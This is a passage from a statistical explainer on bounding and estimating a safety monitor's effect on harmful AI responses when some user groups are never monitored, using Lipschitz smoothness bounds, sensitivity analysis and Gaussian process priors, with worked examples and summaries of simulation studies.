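A separate problem is that the log overstates the monitor's effect when blocked users get the same answer elsewhere. Suppose the monitor blocks 600 harmful answers in C and half of those users get the same answer from another service. The log would show 600 fewer harms, but the monitor would have prevented only 300. The bounds don't correct for this, because the same error would affect the outcomes in A and B, which the method treats as correct.

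### Borrowing from similar conversations

An analyst who doubts that the monitor is harmless in C can instead assume a limit on how much C differs from groups with monitored conversations. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) develops this idea for off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one rule for choosing actions to estimate how another rule would perform. Here, the first rule is the service's current monitoring, and the second is to monitor everyone.

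Their main assumption is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast the average outcome can change as the covariates change. Let μ(x) be the harm rate with the monitor among conversations with covariates x, and d(x, x′) the distance between two sets of covariates. Then for every pair,

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

A small L means that similar conversations must have similar harm rates. As L grows without limit, the bounds approach the worst case.

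To find the lowest possible harm, Khan and colleagues set up a linear program, a search for the smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. It chooses a harm rate tᵢ for each conversation, subject to these conditions:

- Any two rates differ by at most L times the distance between the conversations.
- Where the log has monitored conversations, tᵢ equals the rate that a fitted model gives.
- Every rate lies between 0 and 1.

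With n conversations there are about n² constraints, and solving a general program of this kind could take on the order of n⁵ steps. This one has a direct solution. For a conversation i with no chance of monitoring,

lowest tᵢ = the larger of 0 and max over j of ( μ̂(Xⱼ) − L × d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ),

where j runs over conversations that could have been monitored and μ̂ is the fitted model. The highest value is the smaller of 1 and the minimum of μ̂(Xⱼ) + L × d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

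The shortcut works because exempt conversations, which have no comparisons, add no useful limits to one another's effects. The route from a monitored conversation to an exempt one through another exempt conversation is at least as long as the direct route, so the limit it gives is never tighter. The analyst only has to check direct distances, which takes about n² steps. For 10,000 conversations, that is roughly 10⁸ steps instead of 10²⁰.

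Applying the formula to whole groups instead of conversations shows how it works. Suppose C's monitored harm rate is within 1 point of A's, which is 0.8%. C's rate must then be between 0% and 1.8%, which puts the average effect between −1.27 and −1.09 points. If C's rate also had to be within 1 point of B's rate of 1.5%, its minimum would rise to 0.5%, and the range for the average effect would narrow to between −1.22 and −1.09 points. The second condition is hard to justify, though, because B's and C's harm rates differ by 2 points without the monitor.

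Khan and colleagues also consider monotonicity in the covariates, such as an average outcome that never falls as a risk score rises. This differs from assuming that the monitor never adds harm, because it compares different conversations under the same treatment. Without the monitor, C has the lowest harm rate, followed by A and then B. If the order stayed the same with the monitor, C's rate would be at most 0.8%:

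| Assumption about C's harm rate with the monitor | Possible rate | Effect in C, in points | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −1.0 to +99.0 | −1.27 to +8.73 |
| Within 1 point of A's rate | 0% to 1.8% | −1.0 to +0.8 | −1.27 to −1.09 |
| The monitor does not raise it | 0% to 1.0% | −1.0 to 0 | −1.27 to −1.17 |
| No higher than A's rate | 0% to 0.8% | −1.0 to −0.2 | −1.27 to −1.19 |

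### Testing the smoothness bounds

Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on real data after hiding some of the outcomes. The first test used 1,299 yeast proteins in four classes. Each action was a guess at a protein's class, and the outcome was 1 if the guess was right. The logging rule never made a guess that a fitted model gave less than a 5% chance, but the rule being evaluated sometimes did.

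With 10,000 resampled observations, the bounds came within 0.01 of containing the true value in 97% to 98% of trials for L between 3 and 5. At L = 2 they did so in only 9.5%, mostly because the fitted model was steeper than the constraint allowed, which left the program without a solution. The lack of a solution can therefore alert an analyst that L is too small. With 1,000 observations, even the worst-case bounds came that close in only 75% of trials. The bounds don't account for sampling error, so they are not confidence intervals.

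The second test resembles a change to a safeguard's scope. Yahoo had shown news articles at random to visitors to its front page, and the outcome was whether a visitor clicked. Khan and colleagues simulated a more selective logging rule that never showed certain articles to visitors who seemed unlikely to click, then evaluated rules that would show those articles to more visitors. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data lacked a comparison, depending on the rule.

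Extrapolating from a model overestimated the number of clicks. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case bounds. With larger values of L, they consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the original random data. This overlap could be checked only because Yahoo had run the experiment that the simulated log lacked.

With many covariates, most conversations are far apart, so L × d is large and the bounds are wide. The bounds also take more data to estimate. Khan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the squared error of any estimator of these bounds can shrink no faster than n to the power −2/(k + 2), where k is the number of covariates. At that rate, halving the squared error takes about 11 times as much data with five covariates and about 2,000 times as much with 20.

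Khan and colleagues left confidence intervals for future work, and Koo and colleagues later supplied them for treatments that vary in amount. For each value outside the range of the data, Koo and colleagues take the nearest well-supported point and allow the outcome to differ from the outcome there by up to L times the distance. These nearest points all lie on the edge of the supported region, where standard inference fails, so the method moves each point slightly inwards. This makes the bounds a little wider but much easier to estimate. A similar approach could suit monitors with adjustable thresholds.

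*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) shows that the effect can be identified as a single number even when overlap holds for only some of the covariates, under restrictions weaker than a linear outcome. The estimate then relies on those restrictions holding where there are no data. This approach would help little if the only covariate were a group label, because there would be no curve to extend from groups A and B to group C.

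### How irregular would the outcomes have to be?

The log cannot show how sharply outcomes change where treatment never occurred, so L is hard to choose in advance. In *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) instead raise L until the conclusion fails, then ask whether outcomes could plausibly be that irregular.

Their method splits the average effect into two parts, one from cases with good overlap and one from the rest. They compute an ordinary confidence interval for the first part. For the second, they estimate each missing outcome from nearby cases that had the other treatment, and widen the interval by the largest bias that any outcome function with constant L could produce. They then add the two intervals, each at a stricter confidence level, to get one for the full population. An earlier method by Timothy Armstrong and Michal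 Kolesár applied the worst-case calculation to everyone, which made its intervals much wider than necessary.

To judge whether a value of L is plausible, Ma and colleagues measure slopes where overlap is good. The slope for each pair of cases there is the difference in their predicted outcomes divided by the distance between them. For each case, they take a high percentile of its slopes, and they then use the largest result across cases and treatments. In one simulation, the 80th percentile gave L = 5, which could understate the uncertainty, while the 95th gave L = 14 and reliable coverage.

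They also used a randomised experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people bonuses for finding work. From 539 participants, they created artificial observational data in which people with the most extreme predicted effects had little overlap. Intervals from the trimmed data missed the full population's effect more often as overlap worsened. At the 95th percentile of slopes, the new intervals contained the effect in the poorly overlapping group in all 100 runs, so they were wider than a 95% interval needs to be. The method also assumes bell-shaped noise and, in these tests, known propensities.

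In the invented month, the average effect reaches zero only if C's monitored harm rate is 1.27 / 0.1 = 12.7%. That is 11.9 points above A's rate, while no two groups in the log differ by more than 2 points under the same treatment. Among C's 100,000 conversations, the monitor would have to cause 11,700 more harmful ones than it prevents. The conclusion that the monitor reduces harm on average is therefore very robust, even though the worst-case range includes zero.

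It is much less clear whether to end the exemption. The monitor would do harm in C if the firms' monitored rate exceeded 1.0%, which is only 0.2 points above A's monitored rate. The monitored rates of A and B differ by 0.7 points, so a 0.2-point difference between A and C would not be surprising. A log can therefore be enough to determine the sign of the average effect but not the sign of the effect in C.

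### Defending a smoothness constant

To choose L, analysts can start with the slopes where overlap is good. Khan and colleagues treat the steepest slope in the fitted model as a minimum for L. Ma and colleagues use a percentile of the slopes because noise can inflate the maximum, but some pairs of cases then have slopes steeper than the chosen L. Both methods depend on the fitted model, and Khan and colleagues recommend smooth models because decision trees produce sudden jumps that can make the slopes very large.

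The size of L can be interpreted only with the distance measure. Ma and colleagues used L = 14 in their simulation, which had one covariate, and L = 0.32 for the Pennsylvania data, which had 60 covariates and much larger distances between people. When the only information is a group label, the distance d is arbitrary and only the product L × d matters. The analyst should then state the assumption directly, for example as "C's monitored rate is within 1 point of A's".

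The unmonitored conversations offer some support for that figure. Without the monitor, C and A differ by exactly 1 point, so we are assuming that the monitor would not widen this gap. The monitor narrowed the gap between A and B from 1.0 points to 0.7. This evidence comes from a single pair of groups, and it would be stronger if the same pattern held across topics and types of account.

Khan and colleagues suggest stating what a policy must achieve and then finding the largest L at which the bounds still guarantee it, rather than committing to one value of L. In the Yahoo data, for example, one rule was certain to reach a 4.5% click rate as long as L was at most 0.5. An analyst can then ask people who know the system whether a larger value is realistic. Lipschitz bounds allow any slope up to L and rule out steeper ones, whereas a Gaussian process prior makes large changes improbable but still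 possible.

People who know the system should look especially for abrupt changes in the safeguard's effect. For instance, a monitor that read only the first ten pages of a document could work well on every consumer chat but miss everything after page ten of a firm's report. No constant estimated from the chats would reflect that jump.

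## How does a Gaussian process prior widen uncertainty where overlap is thin?

A Gaussian process prior assigns probabilities to how far the exempt firms (group C) might differ from groups with monitored conversations, rather than setting a hard limit on the difference. Under this prior, similar cases probably have similar effects, and the less similar two cases are, the less we can learn about one from the other. The estimate for C therefore has an interval that widens as comparable cases become scarcer.

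The method is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible effects, and updates it with the log to get a posterior. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. The log has no monitored conversations from C, so C's posterior combines the log's evidence about other groups with the prior's assumptions about how similar the groups are.

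### Two correlated effects

Suppose that before seeing the log, an analyst thinks the monitor's effect in each of groups A and C is equally likely to be positive or negative, and is probably within a point or two of zero. The analyst can express this belief as a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation η of 1 point. The analyst also expects a monitor that works well for consumers to work fairly well for firms, and so gives the two effects a positive correlation, ρ.

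If the analyst then learns A's effect, τ_A, exactly, the distribution for C's effect has

mean ρ × τ_A and variance η² × (1 − ρ²).

C's effect keeps its prior distribution if its correlation with A's effect is 0, and must equal A's effect if the correlation is 1. Between these values, the uncertainty about C falls more slowly than the estimate moves toward A's effect. A correlation of 0.6 moves the estimate 60% of the way from zero to A's effect but lowers the standard deviation by only 20%.

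### From two groups to a whole function

A Gaussian process applies the same reasoning to any number of cases. It needs a rule, called a kernel, that gives the covariance between the effects in any two cases. Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, use the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = η² × exp(−½ (d/l)²).

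Here d is the distance between the two sets of covariates, the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The amplitude η is the prior standard deviation of the effect in any single case. The length scale l determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The correlation is 1 for identical cases, 0.61 for cases one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

A function has infinitely many values, but the analyst only has to work with a few of them. As the textbook section *12.4 Gaussian processes* explains, inference about a function at a finite set of points requires only those points. Suppose the analyst has n noisy observations y of a function, with noise variance σ². For a new case x\*, the posterior has

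mean = m(x\*) + kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m),

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k.

K is the n × n table of covariances among the observed cases, k is the list of covariances between the new case and each observed one, m is the prior mean, and I is the identity matrix, used to add the noise variance to K's diagonal. The variance starts at its prior value, η², and the second term subtracts the part that the observed cases explain. If the new case is far from all of them, every entry of k is close to zero, so almost nothing is subtracted and the mean and variance stay close to their prior values.

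The variance formula does not include the outcomes y, so for fixed settings of η, l and σ, the width of the interval depends on where the observations lie. Surprising outcomes can widen the interval only by changing the analyst's estimates of those settings.

At one extreme, an infinite length scale makes the effect the same for everyone, as in the linear regression that gave C an effect of −1.21 points. At the other, with a length scale close to zero, no case provides information about any other, so C's effect keeps its prior distribution.

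Choosing one length scale becomes harder with many covariates. If a conversation has 1,024 independent covariates, each with a standard deviation of 1, two random conversations are typically about 45 units apart. A length scale of 1 would make the effects for almost all pairs of conversations practically unrelated, and a length scale of 45 would give nearly every pair a correlation of about 0.6. Zhu and colleagues use a single length scale for all covariates but suggest that separate ones might better reflect each covariate's importance.

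### A baseline function and an effect function

Zhu and colleagues model the outcome in two parts, a baseline and an effect that applies only to treated cases:

Y = μ(X) + Δ(X) × T + ε.

For cases with covariates X, the baseline μ(X) is the expected outcome without the safeguard, and Δ(X) is the safeguard's effect. The term ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ². μ and Δ have separate Gaussian process priors, each with its own amplitude and length scale, so an analyst can let the harm rate vary sharply from topic to topic while assuming the monitor's effect changes more gradually.

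The baseline's prior mean is a linear regression on the covariates, so the estimated baseline moves towards that regression where data are scarce. The effect's prior mean is zero, reflecting a belief that effects, and differences in effects, are small. The average treatment effect is the mean of Δ(X) over everyone in the data, including people without a comparison. The estimand therefore stays the same, whereas trimming or overlap weights would change it.

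The model also needs no propensity scores and no cutoff between good and poor overlap, but it still relies on consistency and no unmeasured confounding. If group B's volunteers are more careful than other developers, the monitor's estimated effect will include the effect of their care, and part of that error may carry over to the estimate for group C.

### Deriving the variance for an untreated case

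The simplest example has one treated subject and one untreated subject at distance d. Suppose we know the baseline for both.

1. Subtract the baseline from each outcome. The treated subject's remainder is its effect, Δ₁, plus noise. The untreated subject's remainder is only noise, because T = 0 removes the effect from the equation. All the information about either effect therefore comes from the treated subject.
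2. The treated subject's remainder has variance η² + σ². Its covariance with the untreated subject's effect, Δ₂, is η² × exp(−½ (d/l)²), the value of the kernel.
3. Learning one Gaussian quantity lowers the variance of another by their squared covariance divided by the variance of the first. Squaring the covariance removes the ½ from the exponent.

The variance of the untreated subject's effect is therefore

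η² × [1 − s × exp(−(d/l)²)], where s = η² / (η² + σ²).

The share s is the fraction of the variation in the treated subject's remainder that comes from the effect rather than noise. If the amplitude and the noise standard deviation are both 1, s is 0.5. The variance is then 0.50 when the two subjects have identical covariates, 0.82 when they are one length scale apart and 0.99 at two length scales.

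As the distance grows, the variance levels off at its prior value, η². The width of the interval for a very unusual group is therefore limited by the amplitude η, which the analyst sets or the model learns from other groups. By contrast, the allowance for extrapolation keeps growing with distance under the smoothness limit that Ma and colleagues use.

The same formula shows what more data can do. In a deployment log, one conversation is a very noisy measurement. At a harm rate of 1%, its outcome has a standard deviation of about 10 points, ten times the prior standard deviation of the effect. Averaging n similar conversations divides the noise variance by n, so it takes about 100 monitored conversations to bring the noise down to 1 point. The table gives the variance of the effect in an unmonitored case, depending on how many monitored conversations there are at the nearest point and how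 far away that point is:

| Monitored conversations at the nearest point | At the same point | One length scale away | Two length scales away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 6,000 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

Collecting more monitored conversations at a point eventually removes all the uncertainty there, so a longer log would narrow the interval within group B. One length scale away from that point, going from 6,000 monitored conversations to an unlimited number lowers the variance by only 0.01.

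### The exempt firms

The calculation for group C uses A's effect of −1.2 points, which we can take as known because its standard error is only 0.03 points. We assume a prior standard deviation of 1 point and a distance of one length scale between A and C, which is equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.61 between the effects in the two groups. For simplicity, we ignore B's information about C.

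The estimate for C is 0.61 × (−1.2) = −0.73 points. The variance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63, so the standard deviation is 0.80 points and the 95% credible interval runs from −2.29 to +0.83.

C has a weight of only 0.1 in the average effect over all traffic, so the estimate is −1.17 + 0.1 × (−0.73), or −1.243 points. C's uncertainty contributes ±0.156 points, and sampling error in the identified part contributes ±0.10. Combining these as independent errors gives ±0.185, for an interval of about −1.43 to −1.06. The monitor clearly reduces harm on average, but C's own interval includes zero, so it may not help the firms at all.

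Unlimited data on A would barely narrow C's interval. Setting A's standard error to zero changes the interval's half-width by less than 0.001 points. The remaining uncertainty comes from the assumed correlation and prior standard deviation.

#### The pull towards zero

The estimate for C is a weighted average of A's effect, with weight 0.61, and the prior mean, with weight 0.39. Because the prior mean is zero, the estimate is 39% closer to zero than A's effect. An analyst who had expected the monitor to lower harm by half a point would use a prior mean of −0.5 and get an estimate of −0.92 instead of −0.73, with an equally wide interval.

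*Robust and Data-Adaptive Integration of Nonconcurrent Data in Platform Trials* (2026) analyses this kind of error in a similar model. Platform trials test several treatments and can add new ones during the trial, so some control patients joined before a given treatment was available. The paper splits the estimate's bias into a baseline part, which disappears if the prior mean for the baseline is correct, and an effect part, which disappears if the true effect is constant over time and equal to its prior mean. In the invented month, 100,000 unmonitored conversations give a precise estimate of C's baseline, so almost all the risk of bias comes from the effect part.

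A pull towards zero makes a harmful safeguard look less harmful, just as it makes a helpful one look less helpful, so it is not always cautious. If the monitor had raised A's harm rate by 1.2 points, the same calculation would put the increase in C at only 0.73 points.

#### Impossible values

The bell curve for C puts 37% of its probability on effects below −1.0 percentage points. Such effects are impossible because C's unmonitored harm rate is 1.0% and a harm rate can't be negative, but the model doesn't include that constraint.

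One remedy is to discard the impossible values and rescale the rest. This moves the mean from −0.73 to −0.26 points and gives an interval from −0.97 to +0.98. Because the mean moves so much, −0.73 is not a reliable summary for C. The probability that the monitor increases harm in C also rises from 18% to 28%, even though there is no new evidence about the firms.

#### Sensitivity to the prior

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed distance between A and C:

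| Distance from A, in length scales | Correlation with A's effect | Estimate for C, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −1.06 | −1.98 to −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.61 | −0.73 | −2.29 to +0.83 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.16 | −2.10 to +1.78 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −1.97 to +1.95 |

The interval excludes zero only if the distance is below about 0.56 length scales, or equivalently if the correlation is above 0.85. An analyst who claims from the log that the firms benefit is therefore also claiming that the effects in A and C are that strongly correlated. When the groups are identified only by a label, people who know the monitor and the firms will find it easier to debate a correlation than a distance.

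The amplitude affects only the interval's width. Halving the prior standard deviation to 0.5 points keeps the estimate at −0.73 points but narrows the interval to between −1.51 and +0.05. The invented log would be little help in choosing the amplitude, because it contains only two observed effects, −1.2 and −1.5 points.

The estimate and its interval also depend on the kernel's shape. Zhu and colleagues considered three alternatives to the squared exponential, including a simple exponential, exp(−d/l), which falls faster at short distances. At a distance of one length scale, it gives a correlation of 0.37, which leads to an estimate of −0.44 points for C, with an interval from −2.26 to +1.38.

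If B were also included and all three groups were one length scale apart, B's larger drop would move C's estimate to about −1.0, with a slightly narrower interval of −2.5 to +0.4. At that estimate, the monitor would remove all harm among the firms.

The method also may not suit C at all. Zhu and colleagues designed it for practical violations of positivity, where they expect people who lack a comparison to be fairly close to people who have one. They leave trimming and weighting as options for structural violations, and warn that overlap can be too poor for any reasonable estimate for the whole population. The formulas use only distances, so the result is the same whether C lacked the monitor because of a contract or by chance. If the contracts exist because the firms do unusual work, the true distance should be larger than the one computed from the recorded covariates.

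### Yes-or-no harms

The bell-shaped noise in the basic model suits continuous outcomes, such as a severity score. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, Zhu and colleagues use a probit model:

P(Y = 1) = Φ(μ(X) + Δ(X) × T),

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, using the area under a standard bell curve. It converts 0 into 50%, −2 into 2.3% and −3 into 0.1%. The two functions keep their Gaussian process priors, but they now describe a hidden score instead of the harm rate. The effect on the harm rate is Φ(μ + Δ) − Φ(μ), which can never push the rate below zero.

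In group A, harm rates of 2.0% and 0.8% correspond to scores of −2.05 and −2.41, so the monitor lowers the score by 0.36. C's unmonitored rate of 1.0% corresponds to a score of −2.33. With a prior standard deviation of 0.3 on the score scale (roughly comparable to the earlier 1 point) and the same correlation of 0.61, the monitor's effect on C's score is −0.22, with an interval from −0.68 to +0.25.

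Converted back to a percentage, C's harm rate with the monitor would have a median of 0.55% and a 95% interval from 0.13% to 1.90%. The median effect in C is −0.45 percentage points, with an interval from −0.87 to +0.90. All of these values are possible, so the probit version is better for rare harms. The interval is lopsided because the harm rate can rise much further than it can fall.

The score scale also makes it easy to accidentally choose an unreasonable prior. For C, a modest-looking amplitude of 2 would mean that an effect one standard deviation above zero raises the harm rate from 1% to 37%. Zhu and colleagues gave each amplitude a prior distribution with a mean of 2 in their main simulations. Ample data can override such a prior, but an analyst studying rare harms should still convert the prior into harm rates before using it.

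### One process for each arm

An analyst can instead fit one Gaussian process to the monitored conversations and another to the unmonitored ones, then take the difference between their predictions. The R package *gpss* (Cho, Kim and Hazlett, 2026) makes this fairly easy by leaving the user no settings to choose, down from three.

Uehara (2026), in *Calibrated Inference for the Conditional Average Treatment Effect in the Few-Placebo Regime*, applies this approach to studies in which one arm is much smaller than the other. If the two processes predict m₁(x) and m₀(x), with standard deviations s₁(x) and s₀(x), the effect has

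mean m₁(x) − m₀(x) and variance s₁(x)² + s₀(x)².

The standard deviations describe uncertainty about the average outcome at x and leave out the noise in a single future outcome. Where an arm has little data, its standard deviation is larger, which widens the interval for the effect.

Uehara argues for this approach by comparing it with a common alternative, which fits a single curve to the small arm, uses it to fill in missing outcomes and then computes an error bar. With little data, a fitting method usually smooths heavily, which biases the curve. Suppose the curve puts B's monitored harm rate at 1.8% when it is really 1.5%. Every effect the analyst computes from it will be near −1.2 points instead of −1.5. The error bar measures only scatter around −1.2, so it leaves out the 0.3-point bias. A Gaussian process instead keeps every curve that is reasonably consistent with the data and the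 prior. Its average prediction is biased too, as the pull towards zero shows, but its interval allows for an error of that size if the true curve resembles those that the prior makes likely.

The two kinds of model can give substantially different estimates for a never-treated group. With one process per arm, C's unmonitored harm rate does not affect its predicted monitored rate. Suppose the prior for monitored harm rates is centered on the arm's overall rate of 0.81%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and a correlation of 0.61 between A and C. The predicted monitored rate in C is then 0.81%, and the estimated effect is only −0.19 points, with an interval from about −1.75 to +1.36.

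If C's unmonitored rate had been 3.0%, this model would have estimated an effect of −2.19 points, much as normalised weighting would. The model of Zhu and colleagues would have kept its estimate of −0.73, because it carries over the effect rather than the monitored rate. The choice between the two models depends on whether the effect or the monitored rate varies less between groups. In the log, the monitored rates of A and B differ by 0.7 points and their effects by 0.3, which slightly favours carrying over the effect. Another reason to put both functions in one model, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that treated and untreated cases then both help to fit it.

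Using a separate process for each arm has an advantage for groups that always have a safeguard, such as teenagers who state their age when they sign up for ChatGPT. Their logs contain only the sum of the baseline and the effect, so a model with separate baseline and effect functions has to divide that sum using its priors. If both functions have the same amplitude and no other group is close enough to be informative, the model assigns half of any deviation from the prior mean to each. If the teenagers' harm rate is 2 points lower than the prior baseline, the model would attribute 1 point of the difference to the safeguard, even if teenagers simply ask less risky questions. It would also halve the variance of the effect, although the log has no comparison for this group. With a separate process for the unprotected arm, the uncertainty about the missing outcome would stay at its full prior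 value.

### Drawing from the posterior

The analyst rarely knows the amplitudes, length scales and noise variance in advance. Uehara chooses the values that make the observed data most probable and then treats them as fixed. Zhu and colleagues put priors on these parameters and estimate them with the rest of the model, so uncertainty about them also widens the intervals.

No simple formula gives the resulting posterior, so they draw samples from it. Each round of the sampler updates one part of the model while holding the rest at their current values:

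1. Propose new values for the baseline's length scale and amplitude, one at a time. Accept a proposal if it makes the model fit the data and priors better, and otherwise accept it only some of the time.
2. Draw the regression coefficients in the baseline's prior mean, and then the baseline for every case.
3. Repeat the first step for the length scale and amplitude of the effect function, and draw the effect for every case.
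4. Propose a new noise variance and accept or reject it in the same way.

At the end of each round, the analyst averages the effects over all cases to get one draw of the average treatment effect. In their simulations, Zhu and colleagues discarded the first 10,000 rounds, ran another 5,000 and kept every fifth, leaving 1,000 draws. The middle 95% of the draws form the credible interval. The sampled effects stay close together where there are plenty of comparisons, but they spread out in a group like C because many values fit the log equally well.

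The probit version adds a step that draws a hidden score for each case, positive if harm occurred and negative if it did not. It also computes each effect as a difference between two probabilities, but the rest of the sampler works as before.

### A million rows

The sampler inverts matrices with one row and one column per case, so its computing time grows with the cube of the sample size. Zhu and colleagues simulated 500 people at a time, so each inversion takes on the order of 10⁸ operations. The invented month has 1,000,000 conversations, so its covariance matrix would take up about 8 terabytes and each inversion would need around 10¹⁸ operations. The sampler would repeat this over thousands of rounds.

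Combining conversations that have the same covariates makes the problem smaller without changing the model. These conversations share the same baseline and effect, so the matrix needs only one row for each kind of conversation. If the group label is the only covariate, a million conversations reduce to three rows. If the covariates distinguish 10,000 kinds, the number of operations falls by a factor of a million. The analyst should then model the number of harmful conversations of each kind instead of treating the harm rate as bell-shaped, because at a harm rate of 3%, about 40% of kinds with 30 conversations would contain no harmful ones.

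Grouping does not help directly when the covariates encode the text of a message, because almost no two messages are identical. The analyst could instead fit the model to all 6,000 monitored developer conversations and a sample of the rest, then average the effects using each group's share of the original traffic. A simple random sample of 5,000 conversations would include only about 30 monitored developer conversations, and probably none or one of those would be harmful.

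Other methods approximate the full matrix using a smaller set of m representative points, which reduces the computing time to roughly n × m². Some of these methods build every function out of curves centred on the representative points. Far from all of those points, every curve is close to zero, so the approximate model has almost no variance there, wrongly implying near certainty about the groups with the least data. An analyst can guard against this by placing some representative points among the exempt firms and checking that the variance for a very distant case rises to η² instead of falling to zero.

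## Can the widened intervals be trusted?

The Gaussian process interval for the exempt firms (group C) is wide, but it can still fail to contain the true effect. Researchers usually check an interval method by its coverage, the share of simulated data sets in which a 95% interval contains the known effect. Gaussian process intervals mostly have good coverage when there are few covariates and the missing comparisons lie close to existing ones, and poor coverage when there are ten or more covariates. Good coverage in simulations is also weak evidence about C, which differs from the other groups by a label and a contract.

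### Tests with few covariates

Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 500 people and three covariates. In their simplest test, the outcome was a linear function of the covariates and the treatment raised it by 2 for everyone. To reduce overlap, they shifted the treated people's covariates away from those of the untreated.

Their main competitor was the method in *Estimating Population Average Causal Effects in the Presence of Non-Overlap* (Nethery, Mealli and Dominici, 2018), which studied whether natural gas compressor stations raise cancer deaths in nearby counties. The method first finds the range of propensities where both arms have enough cases. It estimates effects in that range with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a sum of many small decision trees. It then fits a spline, a flexible smooth curve, to those effects and extends it to everyone else, adding variance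 for the extrapolated cases.

These were the results with substantial non-overlap:

| Method | Average estimate (truth: 2) | Average standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1.97 | 0.115 | 94.7% |
| Linear regression | 2.00 | 0.112 | 95.5% |
| Bayesian causal forest | 1.97 | 0.130 | 96.2% |
| Trees plus spline | 1.98 | 0.288 | 99.7% |

The Gaussian process intervals were 40% as wide as those from trees plus spline and still had the right coverage. But the test was easy because the effect was the same for everyone, so any method that carried it over from the overlap region would be right. The Gaussian process intervals were also almost as wide as those from linear regression. The test therefore shows that the Gaussian process loses little precision, but not that its widening protects against error when the effect is different outside the overlap region.

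A harder test came from Nethery and colleagues' own simulations, where the effect changes with the covariates. At the poorest overlap, the methods separated sharply:

| Method | Average error | Average standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | −0.009 | 0.041 | 99.5% |
| Trees plus spline | +0.026 | 0.087 | 99.8% |
| Single BART model | −0.073 | 0.058 | 70.5% |
| Bayesian causal forest | −0.087 | 0.020 | 18.9% |
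| Linear regression | −0.316 | 0.106 | 13.7% |

The Gaussian process did well here mainly because its estimates were accurate. A Bayesian causal forest uses one set of trees for the baseline and another for the effect. Trees predict a constant value beyond the last data point, but the true effect kept changing there. The forest's average error was 0.087, so even intervals as wide as the Gaussian process's (±0.080) would have missed the true effect about half the time. The simulation also had no random noise in the outcomes, which Zhu and colleagues suggest may be why coverage exceeded 95%.

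With noise and more strongly varying effects, the Gaussian process's coverage fell to 65.7% with some non-overlap and 69.2% with substantial non-overlap. No other method exceeded 71%. Much of the shortfall probably arises because the interval describes the average effect among the 500 people in the sample, while Zhu and colleagues compared it with the average in the population they drew the sample from. By their outcome formula, individual effects have a standard deviation of about 4.4 in the milder setting. The average over 500 people therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.20 across samples, more than the reported standard deviation of 0.12. For a deployment log, this mismatch matters more when estimating the effect on next month's traffic than on the logged conversations themselves.

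For yes-or-no outcomes, coverage was between 86% and 92% in four settings. The true effects there were 15 to 28 percentage points, so these results are weak evidence about coverage for a monitor that changes a harm rate of 1% or 2%.

Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024), in *Inference at the data's edge*, tested fitting a separate Gaussian process to each arm on simulated data with one covariate. The covariate ranged from −3 to 1 for treated people and from −2 to 3 for untreated people, and the true effect was 3 for everyone. Across 1,000 data sets of 500 people, the Gaussian process intervals covered the true effect close to 95% of the time where the arms overlapped and more often outside the overlap. Linear regression's intervals covered it too rarely everywhere. BART's intervals hardly widened outside the overlap, so they missed the effect too often there. For the average effect, the typical error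 of the Gaussian process was 24% smaller than linear regression's and 11% smaller than BART's.

In their simulation, Cho and colleagues built the true outcome curves by adding up bell-shaped bumps, and their kernel makes curves of this kind likely. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the method works when its prior is roughly right, but it does not test the method when the prior is wrong.

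### Tests with many covariates

Zhu and colleagues also ran simulations with ten confounders, then added 25 or 50 covariates unrelated to the outcome. The true effect was about −17.4.

| Covariates | Average error, Gaussian process | Average standard deviation, Gaussian process | Coverage, Gaussian process | Coverage, trees plus spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.73 | 0.35 | 43.0% | 52.4% |
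| 35 | −0.91 | 0.27 | 7.2% | 49.2% |
| 60 | −0.72 | 0.30 | 35.4% | 48.6% |

The Gaussian process estimates were only about 4% to 5% off, and their mean squared error was less than a third of that for trees plus spline. An analyst who needed only a rough estimate would prefer them. But their intervals were much too narrow, and adding the irrelevant covariates made them even narrower, even though those covariates increased the distances between people.

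Zhu and colleagues call for further investigation. One possible cause is that their model has a single length scale for all covariates. If irrelevant covariates increase the distance between people, the fitted length scale can become longer, which makes the effects of dissimilar people look more alike. Separate length scales, which Zhu and colleagues suggest for other reasons, might help. Whatever the cause, the result is a serious concern for logs that encode text as covariates, because there can be more than a thousand of them.

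### An application without a known answer

Zhu and colleagues applied their method to 617 critically ill women, 137 of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart. About 45% of the women with a catheter died within 180 days, compared with 46% of those without. After adjustment, the Gaussian process estimated that the catheter raised the risk of death by 2.4 percentage points, with an interval from −3.1 to +9.8. Trees plus spline gave a similar estimate of 3.0 points but a wider interval, from −11.1 to +17.7.

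The Gaussian process interval was the narrowest of the five that Zhu and colleagues compared. Nobody knows the true effect in these patients, so the interval could be narrow because the method is more efficient or because it understates the uncertainty. The analysis adjusted for dozens of patient characteristics, so it is closer to the simulations with many covariates, where the intervals were too narrow, than to those with three covariates.

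### Gaussian processes inside trees

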